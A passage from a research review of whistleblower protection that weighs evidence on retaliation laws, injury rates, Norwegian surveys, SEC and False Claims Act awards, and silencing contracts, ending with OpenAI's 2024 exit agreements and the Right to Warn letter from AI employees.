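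Here *y* is the injury rate in state *s* and year *t*. *PP* is 0 before the state adopts the exception, a fraction in the year of adoption, and 1 afterwards. δ accounts for permanent differences in danger between states, φ for each state's own steady trend, and γ for anything that affected a whole region in a given year, such as a recession. *X* contains other measured conditions, including unemployment and the governor's party, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

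The coefficient β measures the effect of the exception on a logarithmic scale, so it has to be converted into a percentage. In the invented example, β is ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or about −0.134, which converts to the same 12.5% reduction.

Johnson and colleagues' main measure of injuries is the number of OSHA inspections per 1,000 workers that followed serious accidents. Employers had to report any accident that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, and OSHA then had to inspect the site. These data run to 2005, starting in 1979 for the 29 states where OSHA enforces the rules itself and in 1992 for the rest. The second measure is the number of deaths at work that states reported to the National Safety Council, a safety charity, from 1970. Reporting was voluntary, so those records have gaps, but researchers regard counts of deaths as accurate.

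### What happened to injuries

In the simplest version of the model, injuries fell by 12.8% after a state adopted the exception. Deaths at work, taken from a separate source covering different years and states, fell by 12.5%. Johnson and colleagues summarise their estimates as a fall of 11% to 13%, though individual versions of the model range from 9% to 13%.

Injuries fell moderately in the year of adoption and more sharply the year after, and they stayed lower for at least five years. The estimate with the most controls is a reduction of about 11%, but it is less certain, with a plausible range from a fall of roughly 21% to a rise of 1%.

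By a simple calculation, the exception explains about 14% of the fall in the national rate of deaths at work between 1980 and 1994. Over that period, the share of American jobs in states with the exception rose from 39% to 84%. Multiplying that 45-point rise by an effect of 12.4% gives a national reduction of about 5.6%, which is about 14% of the actual 41% fall, from 7.5 to 4.4 deaths per 100,000 workers. Most of the fall therefore had other causes, but 14% is a surprisingly large share for one change in employment law.

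### Rival explanations

Work was becoming safer almost everywhere in these years, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the adopting states were already improving faster in the five years before adoption. They also applied the same model to the number of routine OSHA inspections, which the agency schedules by industry or hazard, and to accidental deaths outside work, neither of which the exception should affect. Neither fell in a way that would explain the result.

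Employers might also have moved jobs out of dangerous industries instead of making those jobs safer. Most versions of the model showed little change in manufacturing's share of employment. One showed a fall of 1.3 percentage points, but this almost vanished when Johnson and colleagues allowed each state its own trend.

To test whether the result could be due to chance, the study repeated its estimate 10,000 times, each time assigning invented adoption dates to randomly chosen states. Only 106 of those runs produced an effect as large as the original estimate.

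Because states adopted at different times, the standard method sometimes uses early adopters as the comparison group for late adopters. If the effect grows over time, this biases the estimate and can even give it the wrong sign. Johnson and colleagues re-estimated the effect with two newer methods that avoid this problem, and the estimates were similar or slightly larger.

Johnson and colleagues had less success showing what employers did differently. They examined about 317,000 routine inspections outside construction and added up the seriousness of the violations found. In the version with the most controls, violations were 13.5% less serious after the law's adoption, which suggests that employers had fixed hazards. In the simplest version the difference was only 4%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They did not test whether workers complained or filed claims more often, the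 step that should connect the law to employers' behaviour.

Employers may have reacted more to the threat of lawsuits than to actual lawsuits. Lawyers and personnel specialists published many articles in the 1980s warning managers about the new rule, and two lawyers wrote in 1984 of "the explosion of wrongful discharge litigation". These warnings could have made managers more careful even if few ever faced a claim. This would explain how a right that few claimants use successfully could still reduce injuries.

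### The size of the penalty

State statutes against retaliation worked less reliably than the court-made exception. Thirty-five states adopted statutes protecting whistleblowers, and 35 adopted statutes protecting people who claim workers' compensation. Injuries fell by about 8% after a state adopted a whistleblower statute, but the estimate varied with the model, and the effect on deaths was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. The compensation statutes had no measurable effect on injuries or deaths.

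Johnson and colleagues think the difference comes from what a losing employer has to pay. Under the exception, a dismissed worker can seek punitive damages, which courts award to punish the employer and which can far exceed the worker's losses. About half of the states with whistleblower statutes allow only reinstatement and back pay, and just two, New Jersey and Montana, allow punitive damages. Under the federal section 11(c), an employer who retaliates faces no fine.

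Deterrence depends on how much an employer could owe as well as how often workers win. In a hypothetical case, an employer with a 10% chance of owing $20,000 in back pay faces an expected cost of $2,000, and may decide that dismissing a troublesome employee is worth it. An employer with a 2% chance of owing $1 million faces an expected cost of $20,000 and is more likely to be deterred, even though workers win less often.

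Statutes with heavier penalties seemed to work better. In the simplest model, whistleblower statutes with punitive damages reduced injuries by 13.2%, compared with 7.8% for those without. Compensation statutes with punitive damages reduced injuries by 7.9%, while those without had no detectable effect.

But the evidence is weaker than the published abstract's claim that statutes improved safety only when penalties were strong enough. In the main results, whistleblower statutes without punitive damages also reduced injuries. In the model with the most controls, the pattern reversed, and statutes without punitive damages reduced injuries by about 16% while those with them had no clear effect. Johnson and colleagues reasonably warn against relying on this reversal, because two states provide too little data for a model with so many controls. For the same reason, the comparison that favours punitive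 damages is not strong evidence either. The contrast between the exception and the statutes in general is better support for the finding, though these also differ in other ways, such as the rules on whom the worker must tell.

### Why unions mattered

The exception reduced injuries mainly where workers had a union. In the simplest model, injuries fell by about 20% in unionised workplaces and about 12% elsewhere, though the 12% fall could not be distinguished from zero. With more controls, injuries fell by about 23% in unionised workplaces and hardly at all elsewhere.

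Johnson and colleagues checked this by comparing states with and without right-to-work laws, which let workers refuse to pay union dues even when a union contract covers them and tend to weaken unions. The exception did not measurably reduce injuries in the 16 states that had such laws by 1979, but it reduced them by 15% to 20% in the other states.

The exception did more for union members than for other workers, even though many union contracts already forbid dismissal without just cause. Johnson and colleagues argue that this happened because the exception gave unions a clear rule to enforce. A union can tell members that the rule exists, help them with the paperwork and support them in a dispute, while a non-union worker may never hear of the court's decision.

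Right-to-work states also tend to favour employers in other ways, and unionised workplaces differ from others in industry and size. The comparisons therefore do not prove that unions caused the difference, but together they are stronger evidence than either alone. If unions did cause it, the exception probably protects fewer workers now than in the 1980s, because union membership has fallen. Johnson and colleagues suggest this as one reason why reports of retaliation remain common even though 43 states have the exception.

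### Why fewer injuries do not mean less retaliation

Johnson and colleagues measured injuries but not dismissals, demotions or threats, so retaliation could have stayed the same or even increased while injuries fell. For example, if more workers claimed compensation after the exception, employers might have dismissed more of them in total while also putting guards on their machines to reduce the cost of claims.

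The study also cannot separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from the effect of protecting people who claim compensation. A claim raises the employer's premium whether or not the worker warned anyone about the danger. No court protected whistleblowing under the exception until 1981, after 15 states had already adopted some form of it. In those states, the date in the data probably marks when courts began to protect claimants, or people who refused to commit perjury, some years before whistleblowers could rely on the exception.

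The study covers danger to workers, who can claim compensation for their own injuries. It does not cover danger to patients, passengers or customers, and the insurance system gives employers no similar reason to protect them. The study is encouraging evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can influence employers, but it does not measure how well the exception protects an engineer who warns that a product is dangerous.

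Protecting speech more generally may also improve safety. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, examines state anti-SLAPP laws, which help defendants defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. It compares sites belonging to the same company in states with and without such laws, which avoids the problem that safer companies may prefer certain states. Injury rates fell at the sites in states that adopted the laws, and fell further where the laws were stronger. But the laws protect neighbours and other critics as well as employees, so the study does not test employment protection.

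### A softer landing after dismissal

A government can also reduce the harm of retaliation without prohibiting it. Higher unemployment benefits, for example, reduce the income a worker loses if the employer dismisses them. After large increases in these benefits, employees filed more safety complaints about their workplaces with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020).

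Complaints rose mainly at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, judging by their weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This pattern supports the idea that fear of losing pay had kept people quiet. If benefits had risen simply because the economy was changing, there would be less reason for complaints to rise mainly at these companies.

The increase in violations means that at least some of the additional complaints were justified. This matters because a common objection to protecting whistleblowers is that it invites unfounded accusations, which a rise in complaints alone could not rule out.

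Unemployment benefits do not stop an employer from retaliating, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos measured complaints and enforcement, not how employers treated the people who complained. Benefits also help only workers who are dismissed, not those whose managers leave them out of meetings. States usually refuse benefits to workers dismissed for misconduct, and a retaliating employer may well give misconduct as the reason.

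Workers can also become more willing to report when they learn that reporting works. OSHA's rule of thumb was to issue a press release about a violation only if the fine was above a certain threshold. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used this rule to compare counties where OSHA publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the fine fell below the threshold.

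In the six months after a press release, complaints to OSHA rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry, but the effect then disappeared. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, which Heese and Leonelli interpret as a sign that fear of retaliation still deterred workers elsewhere from complaining. Better information therefore increased reporting without any new legal protection, but apparently only where workers already had support.

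Heese and Leonelli also found fewer injuries over the following two years, but the size of the estimated drop is a reason for caution. They estimate that 554 press releases produced about 400 additional complaints, 172 additional inspections and 144 fewer injuries. At the earlier rate, those places would have had about 300 injuries in the period measured, so the estimate implies that injuries fell by almost half. The additional complaints seem unlikely to explain all of that drop, and some employers probably improved because OSHA had publicly embarrassed a neighbour.

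*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examines the opposite case, in which complaining becomes more dangerous, and concludes that deterring workers' complaints makes workplaces less safe. Together, these studies suggest that more reporting leads to less harm, at least where an inspector can visit a site and order a repair.

### Norway's surveys after its 2007 law

The American studies measure reporting and harm. Norway is a better place to look for changes in retaliation, because researchers there have repeatedly asked employees about it. In January 2007, Norway gave employees a legal right to report wrongdoing and protection against retaliation for doing so. The main employers' organisations had considered the rules unnecessary, and some feared that disloyal employees would abuse them (Trygstad and Ødegård, 2022, *Ytringsfrihet og varsling fra et arbeidsgiverperspektiv*,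 a report on employers' views).

Trygstad and Ødegård (2019), in *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, compared seven surveys from 2006 to 2018. Their institute, Fafo, carried out three of them and in each asked employees whether they had seen unethical or illegal conduct at work in the previous 12 months that should have been stopped.

| Fafo survey | 2010 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
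| Employees who saw wrongdoing and reported it | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Reporters who said that reporting helped to fix the problem | 50% | 36% | 39% |
| Reporters who suffered reprisals | 13% | 25% | 19% |
| Reporters who would report again | 82% | 71% | 70% |

Reporting stayed level, and the other three measures were worse in 2018 than in 2010. Norway's national statistics office ran the only survey from before the law, in 2006, and found a reprisal rate of 12%, almost the same as Fafo's figure for 2010.

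These figures do not prove that the law failed. The law applied to the whole country at once, so Norway had no equivalent of state B to show what would have happened without it. The 2006 survey is also a weak baseline. It found that 77% of witnesses reported what they saw, which is so much higher than Fafo's figure that the two surveys probably counted different things.

Even the Fafo surveys are not perfectly comparable. The 2016 survey covered only workplaces with more than ten employees, according to Fafo's *Varsling og ytringsfrihet i norsk arbeidsliv* (2016), while the 2018 rules and questions also concerned smaller ones. Each survey also had a modest number of whistleblowers. In 2018, 3,955 people answered, 16% had seen wrongdoing and about half of those reported it, which leaves roughly 330 whistleblowers. With a group that size, chance could move the 19% by about four points in either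 direction.

Trygstad and Ødegård offer four possible explanations for the trend. Employees and managers may not know the rules well enough. Workplaces may have written procedures without discussing how to use them. People may now save formal reports for more serious matters, which provoke more resistance. Or Norwegian workplaces may have become less tolerant of criticism.

Ignorance of the law is probably not the main reason. Fafo's *Whistleblowing and freedom of speech* reports that in 2016 a third of employees had not known about the provisions before the survey, fewer than in 2010. By 2018, 73% knew them at least partly. Over the same period, the share of employees whose workplace had a whistleblowing procedure rose from 37% to 55%. Many respondents said the law was the main reason for the procedure, so the law did lead employers to adopt written procedures.

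The trend is more puzzling because procedures have become more common. Earlier Norwegian research found that reporting was riskier in workplaces without them, which suggests that more procedures should mean less retaliation. Perhaps considerate employers were the first to adopt procedures. If so, their workplaces were safer because of their managers, and requiring other employers to write a procedure would change little. Four in ten of the managers and employee representatives who received reports in 2018 had not checked what happened to the person who reported.

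The kind of problem reported may explain more. In the 2018 survey, the most common subject was destructive management that harmed the working environment, and almost seven in ten people who reported a problem said a manager was responsible. Engelstad and Trygstad (2024), in *Whistleblowing*, found that reports from 2016 to 2022 were largely about psychological and social problems at work. An employee who reports a bullying manager is accusing the person who sets their duties, and the most common reprisal was a reprimand or loss of responsibilities. A report of an unsafe machine may threaten nobody personally. The Norwegian rates may therefore overstate the risk of raising a technical safety concern, and a change in the mix of reports could raise the retaliation rate even if managers behaved as before.

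Retaliation has not become less common since. Fagbladet's *En av fem varslere opplever å bli straffet* (2025), an article in a trade union magazine, reported that one in five whistleblowers were punished and that retaliation complaints to the tribunal that hears them had risen sharply. The rise could mean that retaliation has increased, or that more victims know where to complain. The survey figure does not depend on people knowing about the tribunal, and it is about the same as in 2018.

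### The European Union's stricter rule

The European Union requires its members to protect whistleblowers more strongly than many American statutes do. Its 2019 directive lets employees go straight to the authorities and protects them whatever their motives, if they honestly believe the report is true (Bigus and Momsen, 2023, *Whistleblowing*). Organisations with at least 50 employees must set up a confidential way to report. If an employer treats someone badly after a report, the employer has to prove that the treatment was not retaliation. In principle, this helps employees who cannot see the employer's records.

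The directive protects people who report breaches of listed areas of EU law, or conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws. An employee who objects to a lawful but dangerous decision may still have no protection.

Bigus and Momsen warn that stronger protection may also encourage claims without merit. In Norway, 24% of the people who received reports in 2018 thought that the rules had made groundless accusations easier, but this does not show how many accusations were groundless. The increase in violations that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found is better evidence about the quality of additional complaints, though only for workplace safety in the United States.

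None of these studies found that a law reduced retaliation itself, and the only repeated surveys that tracked retaliation before and after a change in the law found no improvement. There is good American evidence that legal protection can reduce harm, and fairly good evidence that making dismissal less costly for workers increases reporting.

The EU whistleblowing directive could allow a better test, because some countries, including Germany, missed the end-of-2021 deadline for putting it into national law. Researchers could compare the late countries with the punctual ones if employees in both groups had been asked the same question about reprisals before and after the punctual countries changed their laws. Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law doesn't allow this comparison because it took effect across England, Scotland and Wales at the same time.

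## Financial awards and anonymous reports to regulators

Retaliation laws give employees money only if they can prove that an employer punished them. Two large American schemes pay for information whether or not anyone retaliated. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays people whose tips lead to penalties, and lets them report without giving their names.

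### Suing for the government

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986 after abuses by defence contractors. A company that knowingly makes a false claim owes three times the government's loss plus penalties. In fiscal year 2025, settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion, of which $5.7 billion concerned healthcare, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year. The government may never collect the full $6.8 billion because, according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, it includes large judgments under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary.

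The whistleblower files the complaint with a federal court under seal, and the Justice Department investigates without telling the company. The law gives it 60 days, but it usually asks for more time, and most cases stay sealed for about two years. The department then joins about a quarter of the suits. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joins, or 25% to 30% if the whistleblower goes on alone.

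After that decision the court normally lifts the seal and the company receives the complaint, so the seal usually only delays identification. The company may work out who sued much earlier, when investigators demand records or interview staff. A court can also dismiss the suit if the whistleblower discusses it publicly while it is sealed, so an employee who believes that patients are still in danger may have to choose between warning them and keeping the claim.

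### Awards from the SEC

The SEC must pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. It pays more for significant information and for help during the investigation, and less to people who delayed reporting unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. It normally pays the full 30% when that comes to $5 million or less.

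In 2025 the SEC granted an award to a person who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff significant time, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case.

The totals vary widely from year to year. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and those for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

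| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The average award is misleading because the money is distributed so unevenly. Wang found that by August 2026 the SEC had awarded $88 million for the year, nearly 90% of it to three people. Fourteen others received less than $500,000 each.

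Most people who send a tip receive nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from just two people. The SEC turned down 275 award claims that year, in some cases because investigators had never used the claimant's information.

### Reporting through a lawyer

Anyone who reports to the SEC anonymously must do so through a lawyer to qualify for an award. They can stay anonymous to the SEC until the award stage, but their employer may work out who they are sooner.

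| Stage | What happens | How the employee's identity can come out |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The employee takes documents to a lawyer | The company's computer logs may show who opened or copied the files |
| Filing | The employee signs the tip form under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks the employee's identity, submits the tip and keeps the signed form | The SEC can demand the signed form if it suspects deliberate lies |
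| Investigation | SEC staff put questions to the lawyer, then seek records and interviews from the company | Managers can guess from the questions, especially if the employee raised the matter internally |
| Public case | The SEC brings charges | The SEC may have to give the name to the defendant |
| Award | The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the employee has 90 days to claim | The employee must tell the SEC who they are before it pays |

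The SEC does not publish a whistleblower's name even when it pays an award. In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million in an order that identified neither the whistleblower nor the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). An SEC rule also restricts contracts that would stop employees from contacting the agency.

Anonymity is the feature of the two schemes most likely to reduce retaliation, because a manager cannot single out a person they have not identified. It works least well for the many employees who complained to a manager first.

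Anonymity also makes it harder to prove in a later lawsuit that the manager knew who had reported, as it does with an anonymous hotline. But the lawyer's dated filing shows that the employee went to the SEC before the dismissal, which has been a condition of Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation since the Supreme Court's Digital Realty decision.

### What larger awards changed

Federal appeals courts interpret the False Claims Act differently, so the same suit can be worth more in one part of the country than in another. Dey and colleagues used three rulings that raised the likely reward. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit stopped the Justice Department from interfering in settlements of suits it had not joined. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than the amount in their original complaint. In a case appealed in 2007, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than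 the damages. They compared the affected districts with others before and after each ruling, using 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits in the affected districts. The average district received about three a year, so the increase was roughly one more suit every five years. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating each suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about three percentage points.

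Dey and colleagues interpret the longer investigations as a sign that the additional suits contained useful information, since government lawyers can drop an empty claim quickly. The 1994 ruling complicates this interpretation because it gave the department a new reason to join suits, namely to keep control of the settlements. The effects were larger for whistleblowers' suits than for suits the department started itself. This helps to rule out a general change in enforcement, but not an effect of the 1994 ruling, which concerned only whistleblowers' suits.

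Larger awards produced more reports, and probably good ones. The study did not test whether larger awards changed how employers treated the people who reported.

### Whether awards deter fraud

Dodd-Frank's awards began for all listed companies at about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee used companies already exposed to state false claims laws. Some states had such laws covering financial fraud, and a company that deceived investors could be liable under them if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Managers at those companies already had reason to fear a paid whistleblower, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them.

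After 2011, the estimated probability of fraud fell by between 12% and 22% at the newly exposed companies, compared with those that state laws already covered. Exposure to a state law had earlier reduced that probability by 11.5%, and the effect was larger where whistleblowers stood to gain more.

Berger and Lee measured fraud indirectly, using the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is that managers have manipulated them. A lower score may mean less fraud, or accounts that look less suspicious. Still, more generous state laws had a larger effect, as one would expect if the money mattered.

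In their research survey *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on award schemes "rather encouraging". They base this on the additional information the schemes produce, their deterrent effect and their running costs, none of which is a measure of retaliation.

### What a report is worth to the person who makes it

Dey and colleagues estimate the average whistleblower's expected reward at $140,000. This is the product of the average chance of a settlement (18.5%), the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's average share (20%). Employees whose companies dismissed them had a lower chance of a settlement (12%) but a larger average settlement ($8.3 million), which gives an expected reward of about $200,000. Neither estimate deducts lawyers' fees or tax. Those who received a reward waited four years for it on average.

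A hypothetical employee earns $80,000 a year and has a 40% chance of being dismissed for reporting. If dismissed, the employee is out of work for a year and then earns 8% less for ten years, a loss worth about $129,000 today at a discount rate of 5% a year. The employee also has a 10% chance of a $1 million award, paid after five years. If granted, the award is worth about $522,000 today after the lawyer takes a third.

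The expected award is 10% of $522,000, or about $52,000, and the expected loss is 40% of $129,000, also about $52,000. On average, the employee roughly breaks even. If awards and losses are independent, though, 46 of 100 such employees would end up with a large loss or a large gain.

| Outcome | Employees out of 100 | Gain or loss for each, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the job, no award | 54 | $0 |
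| Dismissed, no award | 36 | −$129,000 |
| Keeps the job, receives an award | 6 | +$522,000 |
| Dismissed, receives an award | 4 | +$393,000 |

Nine in ten of the dismissed employees receive nothing. The size of the award depends on the penalty and not on what the whistleblower lost, so the six who kept their jobs receive as much as the four who lost theirs.

An ordinary tip to the SEC has less than a 10% chance of earning an award. In 2025 the SEC made about one award for every 300 tips it received, not counting 12,000 tips sent by two people. The comparison is rough, since those awards were for tips from earlier years, but at such odds the expected award would be about $1,700. Someone with documents proving a large fraud has much better odds, which is presumably why lawyers will take such a case for a share of the award.

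In this calculation, the award does not lower the 40% chance of dismissal. The SEC pays awards from a fund of penalties it has collected, so dismissing the whistleblower does not increase what a company pays towards the award. Awards could discourage retaliation indirectly if managers feared that a mistreated employee would go to the SEC, but they could equally make managers keener to find out who is reporting. The money also comes late, whereas whistleblowers' debt problems are concentrated in the first year.

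### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Critics argue that large rewards attract false or trivial accusations. Fewer than 30% of the suits that Dey and colleagues studied ended in a settlement, and in a 2019 draft they said this raised the concern that many allegations were meritless. In the published version, they found that the share of suits ending in a settlement rose with larger rewards, which suggests that the additional suits were no worse than the others. The SEC has a clearer problem with volume, as the 12,000 tips from two people show. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025.

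Employers also worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money before the company can fix the problem. Larger rewards had no measurable effect on the share of suits in which the employee had complained internally first, and the estimate makes a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Employees who had not complained internally seldom gave a reason, but when they did, it was usually fear of retaliation. Very few of those who did complain internally used a company hotline.

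The SEC's rules encourage employees to report internally. An employee who does so may receive a larger award, and if the employee then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it considers the award. But Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not apply until the employee reports to the SEC, so an employee dismissed before then may qualify for an award and still be unable to sue for retaliation under the act.

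The evidence is less reassuring about delay, since an employee might let a fraud grow to increase the penalty and the award. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to wait before reporting. Interviews suggested that some were confused about whether eligibility depended on the size of the fraud or of the penalty. The experiment measured only intentions, and real whistleblowers also have reasons to hurry, since the False Claims Act bars a suit that repeats an earlier one. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025, so some people do wait, though not necessarily to increase their award.

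### What an award scheme needs

An award scheme can pay only if somebody has broken a law. Catherine Coward, the nurse who warned about understaffing in Georgia, could have claimed an award only if the hospital had also cheated a federal programme, for example by billing for care it did not provide.

Financial awards also require a penalty large enough to share. In 2025 the maximum OSHA fine for a single serious violation was $16,550, so even a 30% award would have been less than $5,000. Penalties usually follow harm, but safety warnings are most useful before harm occurs. When Roger Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger, no accident had happened and there was no penalty to share.

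A regulator needs staff who can judge the tips it receives. SEC staff can check an allegation of false accounts against bank records and emails, but assessing a warning that a control system may fail takes engineers who understand the system.

US vehicle safety law shows that awards can work for physical dangers when companies have a legal duty to act and the regulator can share large penalties with employees who report violations. The law requires manufacturers to recall defective cars promptly. In 2021 the regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai had dismissed him five years earlier.

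Awards also depend on how actively a regulator enforces the law. In fiscal year 2026 the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case, the SEC could have awarded them at most about $330 million.

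## Contracts that silence employees and limits on them

A financial award cannot encourage employees to report if they have signed away their right to it. From July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer Foot Locker gave up any SEC whistleblower award to receive severance pay, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). Unlike most retaliation, which follows a report, contracts like these discourage employees from reporting at all.

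### How the clauses work

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep information secret. About 57% of US employees have one. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) describes an analysis of contracts that became public through trade-secret lawsuits. Of these, 77% explicitly covered trade secrets, but 97% covered anything else the employer considered confidential. About 40% made no exceptions, even for information that was already public. Companies that sue over secrets may write stricter contracts than others, so these shares may be lower among employers in general.

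Jeffrey Wigand, a former executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement. After he gave the television programme 60 Minutes an interview about the health risks of cigarettes, the company won a court order against him, and CBS at first withheld the interview.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, often even after the employee has left. A typical clause bans statements that "disparage or defame the goodwill or reputation of the Company". Truth is usually a defence to a defamation claim, but a true statement can still breach a non-disparagement clause. An engineer who says publicly that a former employer rushes its testing may break the contract without revealing any secret.

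Employers often obtain promises of silence in exchange for severance pay. Most US employers do not owe dismissed workers severance, so they can attach conditions to it. The offer arrives just as the worker's salary stops. A worker who refuses it loses a known sum immediately and may never benefit financially from being free to speak.

Technology companies also pay staff in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. A forfeiture clause lets the company cancel shares if the employee breaks a promise, and some clauses cover shares that have already vested. This can be a stronger threat than a lawsuit, because the company controls the shares and the employee has to go to court to get them back. Employees of private companies depend on the company for longer because they cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher told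 Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth".

Compulsory arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In a survey covered by HR Dive, a trade publication, 39% of workers said they had such a clause. The clauses do not forbid employees to report dangers, but hearings are usually private, so other employees may never learn that a colleague alleged retaliation. The loser also has little chance of appeal. Employees win more often in court than in arbitration, though the cases that reach court may also be stronger.

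In 2010, Congress made clauses that require employees to arbitrate future disputes unenforceable against Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims. Federal appeals courts have still let employers enforce them against Dodd-Frank retaliation claims. Some proposed AI laws would make these clauses unenforceable against AI workers' whistleblower claims.

### Why a void clause can still silence people

American courts would probably refuse to enforce many of these terms against someone who reported a crime to the government. A 2016 federal law also protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking. But employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on their contract.

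Suppose an employee holds $400,000 of vested shares, and there is a 20% chance that the company will use a clause in her contract to cancel them if she reports a danger. To recover them, she would have to spend $100,000 on a lawsuit that she has a 95% chance of winning. Cancellation would therefore cost her $120,000 on average, which is the legal costs plus 5% of the shares' value. Since the chance of cancellation is 20%, reporting costs her $24,000 on average, even though the clause is almost certainly void. If she stays silent, no judge examines the clause, and the company can keep using it.

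Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, quote an employment lawyer who advised companies that a strong letter reminding an employee of their confidentiality obligations might get the employee's critical online review removed. They also describe Pariss Athena, who spoke on a podcast about racism at a technology company where she had interned. She then remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down.

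The Clayman Institute, a gender research centre at Stanford University, collected accounts from 23 employees, many of whom had experienced harassment or discrimination. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's finding that people often comply with these agreements because they expect that breaking them would lead to litigation, lost severance or trouble finding work. The accounts can explain why people comply, but they cannot be used to estimate how many do.

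### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it, according to Vox passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer had told Vox this threat was "egregious and unusual".

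Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $2 million, according to Time, and estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he was free to criticise the company.

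Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, said he had not known about it and called the episode embarrassing.

Vox then published leaked documents, including one dated 10 April 2023 that set up the company handling the equity and carried Altman's signature. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents with such terms and that some departing staff had only a week to decide. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the provision, but it makes his denial harder to accept. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew. Markov filed the declaration to support Elon Musk's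 lawsuit against OpenAI and by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May, less than a week after Altman's first statement, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were employees whom the company had also promised not to criticise. OpenAI changed its terms after press coverage and staff complaints, without a court ruling or a new law.

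The timing mattered because many well-informed people were leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo said in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two had links to Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to do four things:

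1. Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never withhold vested pay as retaliation for such criticism.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise risk concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise risk concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

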